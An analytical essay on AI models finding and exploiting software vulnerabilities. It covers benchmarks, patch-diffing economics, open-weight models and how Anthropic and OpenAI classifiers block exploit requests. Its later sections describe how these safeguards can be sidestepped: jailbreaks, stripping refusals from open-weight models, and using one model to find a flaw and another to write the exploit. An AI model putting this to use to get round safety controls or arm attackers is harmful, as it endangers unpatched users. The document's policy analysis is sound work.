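A developer could have discovered that the canary was missing by inspecting the compiled function, but people rarely check a defence they have no reason to doubt. Anyone who tries to write an exploit has to get past every defence along the way, so they learn about each one even if they hadn't thought to check it. Here, the attempt succeeded where the canary should have stopped it.

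In Fort's experiment, however, all eight small models rated the overflow high or critical just from reading the function, before he told them anything about FreeBSD's defences. When he then explained the compiler setting and the predictable memory, the models he asked all correctly concluded that the canary was absent. So reading can produce the right answer, at least for someone who has the relevant facts. But the high ratings are less impressive because several of the same models also flagged the repaired code. A model that warns about everything will be right about the worst flaws, but it doesn't help anyone choose what to fix first.

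A similar mistake affected the Linux bug that a sanitizer had flagged as an illegal read, although it also allowed writes. Syzkaller, an automated tester, found the bug in November 2024 in code that stores lists of internet addresses for firewalls. An attacker could change only individual bits of kernel memory within a limited range, but that was enough for Mythos Preview's exploit.

The kernel's developers had fixed the bug more than a year before Anthropic published the exploit, so the wrong label did not prevent the fix. It could still have misled administrators deciding how urgently to install the update. A careful reader could have noticed the write without writing an exploit.

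Trying to write an exploit can also lower a severity rating. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that OSS-Scanner had helped to find. curl kept using a piece of memory after freeing it, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data. Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE* how this could let the server run code on the user's machine. Tong's report included a complete test environment for reproducing the problem. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks.

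The curl maintainers rated the flaw high rather than critical because the details of the attack showed that it depends on several conditions. The victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server. The attacker needs to know what kind of machine the victim has, and memory layout differs between systems. Stenberg thinks a real attack would most likely just crash curl. The maintainers would not have learned about the worst outcome or the obstacles to it from a report that showed only a crash.

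Despite these cases, evidence suggests that experts and models usually agree on severity without an exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, the contractors who reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level in 98%. If ratings are normally this reliable, writing an exploit for every bug would be wasteful and possibly dangerous.

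A larger check gave a weaker result. By May 2026, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 1,587 of them (90.6%) were valid, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first check covered the reports Anthropic had sent for review, while the second included only findings the model had rated high or critical, where a mistake can only be an overestimate.

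Neither check provides much evidence about flaws like the one in FreeBSD. In the first, two judges could have agreed because both wrongly assumed a canary was present. The second left out everything the model had rated medium or low, so it could not reveal a serious flaw with one of those ratings. Such flaws may be rare, but nobody can pick them out in advance, or they would already have the right rating.

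Reporters seem to overstate the severity of flaws more often than they understate it. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a flaw in curl. Requiring a working exploit would counter this, but a failed attempt to build one is poor evidence that a bug is harmless. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that separates virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. A customer could use the flaw to write into the memory of the physical machine running them. The model could not build a working exploit, but Carlini and colleagues say the flaw would easily let a customer crash that machine and could form part of a longer attack.

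The FFmpeg flaw was worth fixing too, although it would be hard to exploit and Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical. FFmpeg decodes a video frame in sections and numbers them, with one number reserved to mean "no section here yet". A specially built frame could contain so many sections that a real one received the reserved number. FFmpeg then treated that section as an empty space and wrote outside the memory it had set aside.

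The underlying mistake dates from 2003, but it only became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Before then, no one could have written a working exploit for it. A developer of HAProxy, which distributes traffic between web servers, warned in a reply to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* that old, harmless bugs may likewise become exploitable when someone adds a feature. His project therefore fixes them early, which he expects to save time later, including time spent arguing with reporters about whether a bug counts as a vulnerability.

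### Something to test the fix against

Between 2023 and 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help. The contest defined a proof of vulnerability as input data that reproduces a crash in a test program, so teams could score without taking over a machine.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives the scoring formula for the final. For each challenge, the organisers added up four kinds of points:

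- points for discovering vulnerabilities, each shown by a triggering input;
- points for correct patches;
- points for correctly assessing vulnerability reports;
- bonus points for bundles that linked a proof to its patch and to the matching report.

They then multiplied the total by a measure of accuracy, so wrong patches or assessments reduced a system's entire score. Such a rule discourages the kind of false reports that had overwhelmed curl, where senders lost almost nothing by being wrong.

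In the August 2025 final, the systems identified 77% of the vulnerabilities and patched 61%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, puts the average cost at $152 per task. These results are good evidence that automated defenders can find and fix a large share of flaws without exploits. They are weaker evidence about severity, because the teams did not have to persuade an overworked maintainer to prioritize one bug over another.

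The contest also showed the limits of testing a fix against a single input. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers checked patches by hand afterwards, because a patch can block the triggering input and pass all the normal tests while still being wrong. For instance, it might reject that one input but leave the faulty calculation in place. Testing a patch against one exploit has the same weakness, because the patch can block that attack but not others, so a varied set of trigger inputs is more useful.

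curl's experience points the same way. As soon as the project announces its fixes, people set their AI tools to searching for similar mistakes nearby and for gaps in the fixes themselves. That search can improve a patch whether or not anyone has exploited the original flaw.

Writing detection rules is a more promising use for exploits. A company that can't install a patch immediately may put a filter in front of its servers to block attacks. A filter based on an input that only crashes the program may miss an attack that looks different. This hardly matters for some flaws, such as the FreeBSD overflow, where every attack and every crashing input must send more data than the buffer can hold, so a filter can look for the excess.

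Testing a mitigation does require an exploit. A crash can't show whether randomised memory addresses would stop an attacker, because the program may crash with or without randomisation. The tester needs an attack that works with the defence off, and then has to check whether it still works with the defence on. But most maintainers repairing a single bug don't need this test, which is mainly a task for the people who build operating systems and browsers.

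### AISLE's case for finding and fixing

AISLE holds that defenders need exploits much less often than they need to find, sort and patch flaws. Fort divides the work into scanning a large codebase, spotting a flaw, checking it and judging its severity, and writing the patch. He lists exploit writing last, and only as a possible addition. He judges success by whether maintainers accept a finding and its fix.

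By that measure AISLE has done well. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person has found. Stenberg praises its accurate, detailed findings and the skilled people behind them. In late August 2026, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security had anything left to report about curl. AISLE then sent in 29 reports, and *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says six of its findings became published vulnerabilities.

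AISLE has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a system for finding and fixing flaws. It says it does not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. Fort's small-model experiments are also weaker than they first appear. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models received detailed context, including which code to examine. Fort acknowledges that he tested the models on isolated code and did not ask them to search a whole project.

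That objection concerns how capable small models are, so it does not affect the claim about what defenders need. The curl record supports that claim more directly. Maintainers accepted dozens of findings from a company that does not present exploit writing as its strength, and they fixed them at a higher rate than ever before. If a project intends to fix every confirmed bug anyway, an exploit mostly changes which bugs it fixes first.

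However, the order in which flaws are fixed can matter a great deal, and Fort agrees that defenders still have to judge whether a flaw is exploitable when they set priorities. AISLE has found the most vulnerabilities in curl, but Anthropic reported the one that made the maintainers bring a release forward, and explained how a server could use it to run its own code. Maintainers can rarely interrupt everyone's schedule like this. They have good reason to want an exploit when a flaw looks serious, it is unclear whether the usual defences would stop it, and the answer would decide whether users need the fix now or can wait for the next release.

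## What exploit code adds to an attacker's abilities

The harm a model does by writing an exploit depends on its uplift, which is how much it adds to what an attacker could do without it. A model that wrote an NGINX exploit before depthfirst published one would have provided far more uplift than a model that wrote one afterwards.

A model can help an attacker in four ways:

- Skill: someone who could not have written the exploit at all now has one.
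- Time: the exploit is ready in hours instead of weeks.
- Cost: it takes a few hundred dollars of computing instead of an expert's salary.
- Scale: one person can attack dozens of flaws at once.

An intelligence agency with its own exploit writers would mostly gain time and scale, while an amateur would gain skill. To measure this gain directly, researchers would have to give similar people the same target and let only half of them use the model. The main tests of exploit writing measure what a model can do alone, so any estimate of the gain depends on comparing the model with older models or with what experts usually manage.

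### Firefox and ExploitGym

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the model tried to exploit the bugs it had reported. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, which worked only because the test environment lacked the browser's sandbox. The researchers concluded that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, which gave defenders the advantage.

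A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times in the same test, which still left out the sandbox. In 29 more runs it gained control of the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on.

The figure of 181 is the number of successful runs, not of different bugs. *Section 3*, a web version of the cybersecurity chapter in Mythos Preview's system card, reports that there were 250 runs in total and that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. An attacker would therefore have gained a reliable way to exploit two bugs. That is still a large change from Opus 4.6, which almost never exploited anything in the same test.

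ExploitGym covers many more flaws. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the companies' safeguards disabled. They then repeated the solved tasks with standard defences on. The last column below is the estimated cost of all 898 attempts, including failures, divided by the number of working exploits.

| Model | Solved with defences off | Solved again with defences on | Cost per exploit with defences off |
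|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | About $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | About $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | About $1,300 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | About $1,400 |

Defences cut Mythos Preview's successes by 71% and GPT-5.5's by 83%. They also raised GPT-5.5's cost per exploit to nearly $1,500, excluding the repeat runs.

The scores probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that about 60 to 70% allow an attacker to run code when defences are off. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited just over a quarter of the flaws it could have. More time also helped Mythos Preview, which was still finding new exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after half an hour. An attacker can also try several models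 and keep trying. Across all the runs, including some of six hours, the models together solved 239 of the tasks.

These scores date from spring 2026, and newer models do better. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for approved security researchers, outperforms both GPT-5.5-Cyber and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model is better at finding vulnerabilities, which is a different skill from exploiting them.

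The Chinese company Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 model, released in August, solved 105 of 869 ExploitGym tasks in two hours each, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.1 had solved four of 898. Z.ai ran its own test on slightly fewer tasks, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is the most direct evidence that the model can replace expertise, but it is an anecdote with no count of failed attempts. Engineers at an AI company also know far more about software than most people do.

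### Why patched flaws matter most

A zero-day exploit works on every machine that runs the software, but someone has to find the flaw first. With an N-day, a flaw that already has a patch, the patch shows attackers where to look. Comparing the program before and after the patch, known as patch diffing, used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. In a 2020 analysis of 25 N-days, the security firm Mandiant found that attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

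Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable. The researchers then asked it to write an exploit for each that would turn an ordinary user into an administrator, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. In the two cases they describe in detail, the model started with only a CVE number and a reference to the patch. One of these exploits combined several flaws, and the model finished it in under a day for less than $2,000. A skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days to weeks per bug.

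This success rate does not apply to Linux flaws in general, because the model chose the 40 flaws itself. Some of the flaws were also old enough for other people to have published exploits. In a few cases the model referred to these write-ups, so its success there partly reflects memory.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test on Windows, using 21 kernel flaws that Microsoft had disclosed after the models' training data ended. Windows is closed-source, so the models had to work from the compiled program, which lacks the variable names and structure that make source code easier to read. Mythos Preview crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, and for eight of them it also built an exploit that gave a low-privilege user full control. These eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus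 4.8, a weaker model, came close several times but completed none.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and took full control through one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Administrators use these ratings to decide which updates can wait, but the ratings assume a human attacker with limited time.

The sooner an attacker has a working exploit, the more servers are still unpatched. Suppose that 100,000 servers run a vulnerable program and that their owners update 5,000 a day, starting when the patch comes out. An attacker with a working exploit on day 2 could target the 90,000 servers that are still exposed, compared with 30,000 if the exploit took until day 14.

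The attacker with the early exploit also has longer to use it. The last server gets its update on day 20. Between day 2 and day 20, an average of 45,000 servers are exposed over 18 days, or 810,000 server-days. Between day 14 and day 20, an average of 15,000 are exposed over six days, or 90,000 server-days. Getting the exploit 12 days earlier therefore gives the attacker three times as many targets and nine times as much total exposure.

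Faster updates only partly make up for this. If the owners updated 10,000 servers a day, 80,000 would still be exposed on day 2. But they would finish on day 10, and the total exposure would fall from 810,000 to 320,000 server-days.

Real updates often take longer to begin. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly fast updating. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and does not force a restart until day 11. They calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the update.

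In open-source projects, a fix can also become public before users can install the update. The median gap between the two was 19 days for the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. Working from the published fixes, Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two. These times are the fastest of three attempts per flaw, and the exploits attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, not the whole browser.

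### Whether attackers could use another model

A company achieves little by stopping its model from writing an exploit that attackers can get elsewhere. The most important alternatives are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded copy, and can't take it back.

In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and its safeguards allowed it to help with exploit development. These findings are less alarming because Opus 4.6 had written only two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

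GLM-5.3 arrived two months later. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the model's parameters for two weeks because of the risk. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help and lacks meaningful safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In *a year to fix security*, jyn points out this financial motive but agrees with them.

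*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the independent research group Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated attacker. The group gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes that had not yet reached users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

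It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Unlike Anthropic's Firefox tests, this one involved the whole browser with its normal protections. For the most recent versions, the attack combined a published fix with a separate flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported that flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

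Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, partly to build a realistic offline copy of the target and partly on preliminary tests. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser, where every attack failed. They caution that the Chrome attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

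Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) makes a broader claim about the same model. It reports that GLM-5.3 was given the public advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, and "exploited" more than 200 of them. Anyday counts a reproducible crash as success, so some of these results are only inputs that trigger the flaw. The company does not say how many were working exploits, but it says that 80% of the working exploits had no public equivalent, and it gives a median cost of $25.42.

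Anyday is a vendor promoting a service that supplies such exploits to verified defenders, so it benefits if the exploits seem cheap and necessary. Its cost figure is also far below the $1,000 in Epoch AI's test, perhaps because a single kernel or browser-engine bug is much easier to exploit than a complete browser. The 80% figure is still relevant to uplift because defenders have often treated the lack of a public exploit as a reason to postpone an update, and that reason is much weaker if an attacker can have an exploit written privately.

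Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models vary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3.

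A lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. But Fasano and colleagues say that attackers now have access to models as capable as Mythos Preview. The two views may differ because Epoch AI's index combines many tests. On ExploitGym alone, the score Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 is close to that of GPT-5.5, which was only about four months older. The lag estimate may soon be out of date, since Ament and colleagues noted in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

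Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that such progress has made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. The argument is convincing for attacks that GLM-5.3 can already carry out. An attacker who wants to exploit a newly published Firefox fix doesn't need a closed model, and might prefer to avoid one whose provider keeps records. Open-weight models are also often cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

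This argument is less convincing for harder targets. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that together let it escape V8's own sandbox. OpenAI reported the flaws to Google. This was a different task from the one GLM-5.3 failed, but the result suggests that the best closed models could still give attackers abilities they would struggle to get elsewhere.

A delay of several months, during which only approved users have a capability, also helps if defenders use the time to find flaws and install patches. But by early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, so defenders were still missing much of the benefit.

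### From working exploits to real attacks

An attacker with a working exploit still has to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Suppose a break-in takes 20 days, 10 of them spent writing the exploit. If a model cuts those 10 days to one, the whole break-in takes 11 days. That is a serious change, but much smaller than the tenfold speedup in writing the exploit.

Saxe makes a similar point in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that most organised cybercrime is not held back by any single task. He worries more about private AI agents that help with many tasks at once, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. If he is right, a model that wrote only exploits would help criminals less than you would expect from its test scores, and they could still get a great deal of help from one that wrote none.

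Simulated attacks give some idea of how well models handle the other steps. AISI builds practice networks in which an agent has to get through a chain of weaknesses. One imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did not finish, but it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. On another network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. These networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack.

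Real attacks show that exploits now appear very quickly. Digital Today reports that Google's *M-Trends 2026* describes cases in which attacks began before patches were in place. Attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. A model could have written these exploits, but the timing doesn't prove it, because skilled people can also exploit a simple flaw within a day.

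Other reports show more clearly that attackers use AI, though not that it writes their exploits. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports, on an espionage campaign and on what the company calls "vibe hacking", as examples of attackers directing AI agents through the stages of a break-in. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security describes Russian-language forums where hackers discuss how easily they can get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show that hackers are interested in the model, but not that they have succeeded with it.

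In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren takes the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe they can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

This evidence firmly shows that attackers use AI, but it supports only a tentative conclusion about how often AI writes their exploits. Better evidence may be hard to get, because an exploit need not show who or what wrote it, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers leaves no records with a provider. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that AI rarely writes exploits. The laboratory results are much stronger and show that an attacker with $1,000 for computing and a suitable set-up could have exploited Firefox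 in October.

### Who gains in the end

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, citing fuzzers as a precedent. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people feared that attackers would find more vulnerabilities, and attackers did. But fuzzers are now an essential part of defence, through services such as OSS-Fuzz.

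The reasoning is that a defender can run the same tool before releasing the code, and a bug fixed then is of no use to an attacker. Firefox is an encouraging example. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous regardless". Anthropic makes and sells these models, so the optimistic long-term forecast serves its interests more than the warning about the transition does.

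The comparison with fuzzers has an important weakness. A fuzzer only produces a crash, and most people lacked the skill to turn that crash into an exploit. Models such as Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can both find the crash and write the exploit, so the history of fuzzers is limited evidence of what happens when writing exploits becomes easy too.

More fixes can also help attackers, at least for a while. Ament and colleagues point out that defenders with early access to the best models publish fixes, and each fix can reveal a flaw to attackers before users have the update. Mozilla's 423 fixes made Firefox safer for everyone who installed them, but they also showed attackers 423 places to look for flaws in copies that hadn't been updated.

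According to jyn, deployment is now the difficult part, because models can find and fix flaws faster than people can install the fixes. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 took less than two days to produce each of its Firefox exploits. Ament and colleagues do not predict whether open-weight models will favour attack or defence overall.

Built-in defences that merely make an attack tedious may also lose value. A person may give up after days of tedious work, but a model can run many attempts in parallel. Carlini and colleagues expect these defences to become considerably weaker, but they expect defences that make an attack impossible without some further flaw, such as address randomisation, to remain important.

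The long-run forecast is most plausible for software like Firefox, which has a well-funded team and updates itself. It is much less plausible for industrial control systems and medical devices, which Xiao and colleagues single out because owners can often update them only at fixed times or when the manufacturer allows it. If 10,000 of the 100,000 hypothetical servers were similarly hard to update and never received the patch, they would still be vulnerable on day 20 and to any later exploit for the flaw.

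## Which requests general-purpose models refuse

The best closed models can still write exploits that attackers would struggle to get elsewhere, so Anthropic and OpenAI try to stop the public versions of their models from writing them. Both companies rely mainly on training the model to decline dangerous requests and on safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. Both companies also review usage afterwards for signs of abuse.

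The second layer can hide a weakness in the first. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model with and without its classifiers. The tests covered biology, not hacking, but the layers work the same way. An early variant rarely refused a set of dangerous requests with the classifiers off, but every variant refused them with full safeguards on. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all even without classifiers.

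OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, refused 59% and 91.5% of hacking requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. OpenAI credits the higher rate to better training, though Astra still complied with about one in twelve requests. These figures don't show how the models treat requests without jailbreaks. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

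Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the account making it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, but with much stricter safeguards. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers around four categories of request:

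| Category | Examples | Fable 5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
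| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Some also have legitimate purposes, since security teams often test whether an intruder could hide from their software. Anthropic still blocks them because they can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks.

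Exploit development falls into the second category because security professionals do it as part of their everyday work. Anthropic says the deciding factors are who is doing the work and whether they have permission. It plans to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

Anthropic splits vulnerability finding into two categories according to uplift. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. The company cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose flaws. But it blocks automatic exploit generation because, it says, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

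The uplift test is hard to apply to a request. "Check this file for security flaws" could turn up a simple mistake that any model would notice or one that only a top expert would find. Nobody knows which until the search is over, so a classifier has to judge the answer or block more searches than necessary. What counts as uplift also changes as other models improve.

Anthropic's list does not mention trigger inputs. Producing one could count as identifying a vulnerability or as the first step in developing an exploit. For the OpenBSD flaw, the input alone would be a complete attack because it crashes the machine, and Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks. So a maintainer who wants only a trigger input can't tell from the list whether Fable 5 will provide one.

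### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. It calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for help with security and 100 of them intend harm. With a small margin, the classifier might block 80 of the harmful requests and 300 of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it might block 98 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. The larger margin would stop 18 more attackers but also turn away 1,700 more honest users. That may be worthwhile if the 18 would have received exploits for widely used software, but not if they could easily have found the same help elsewhere.

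The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow type of request, and a wide margin makes it more likely that this type is harmless and was blocked only out of caution.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This works fairly well when an ordinary coding question has set off the classifiers by mistake. It helps much less when the user needs a difficult exploit, because Opus 4.8 is much worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits and can also refuse.

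A classifier that Anthropic added in late June made these mistakes more common in routine coding and debugging.

### How the rules have changed

Anthropic's next general model, Claude Opus 5, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allowed everyone to use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute commercial software.

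SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than with Fable 5. If the change in how source code is handled caused most of that drop, then most of Fable 5's blocks affected people who were looking for flaws in source code or seemed to be. Penetration testing and exploit generation remained off limits, with Opus 4.8 again as the fallback.

Whether someone has a program's source code is a rough way to tell owners from intruders, since outsiders usually have only the compiled version. This test doesn't work for open-source software such as Linux, FreeBSD or NGINX, because anyone can download the source code. Refusing requests that involve compiled programs also blocks some honest work, such as checking a supplier's closed-source program before installing it.

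Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps the ban on exploits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two are still one model with different safeguards. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably mistakes, but the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are.

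OpenAI sets a similar limit. At its release in September, the default version of GPT-6 Astra would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Astra can do much more with the less restricted access that OpenAI gives approved defenders, and it scored 100% that way on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test of V8 flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it also tested the model on 20 newer V8 flaws. On these, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days.

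Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse, but someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out any classifier and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that Kimi K3, a free Chinese model, cannot have guardrails for this reason. That is slightly too strong, because trained refusals still affect people who use the model unmodified. Some developers, such as Z.ai with its recent GLM models, do little to prevent misuse.

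### Can finding and exploiting be kept apart?

Anthropic's rule is easiest to defend when a model is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 this way in early 2026, and SecurityWeek reports a similar gap in Opus 5, which finds vulnerabilities at a rate close to Mythos 5 but is well behind it at developing exploits. Anthropic says it deliberately did not train Opus 5 on offensive tasks.

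Writing an exploit is also closer to harm than reporting a bug, because an attacker may be able to use a working exploit immediately but would still have difficult work to do with a bug report. Maintainers can fix dozens of vulnerabilities without anyone writing exploits for them, as curl's experience with AISLE showed, so a ban on exploits hinders defenders less than a ban on finding flaws would.

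Banning the search for flaws would also withhold an ability that is no longer rare. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and the general-purpose Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, so the models would probably do worse on unknown ones.

The rule's main weakness is that an attacker can get the exploit elsewhere. A good bug report identifies the faulty code and explains how an input reaches it, which is much of what an exploit writer needs. That writer could be a skilled person or an unrestricted model such as GLM-5.3, which built working Firefox attacks in Epoch AI's test.

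For a patched flaw, a general-purpose model's bug report adds fairly little to what the patch reveals. The greater danger is a zero-day, because an attacker could use a permitted search to find an unknown flaw in open-source software, then have another model write the exploit. Fable 5's ban on finding especially difficult flaws reduced this risk. Opus 5 removed much of that protection for source code, since anyone can use it to search for flaws and it finds them nearly as well as Mythos 5.

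Maintainers can run the same searches, so the change may still help defenders overall. But it makes public access to Anthropic's models depend much more on the ban on exploits, which works best when the exploit is hard to write. GLM-5.3 failed every time against Chrome, so an attacker with a Chrome flaw might still need help from a model that refuses to give it, but an attacker with an easier target would not.

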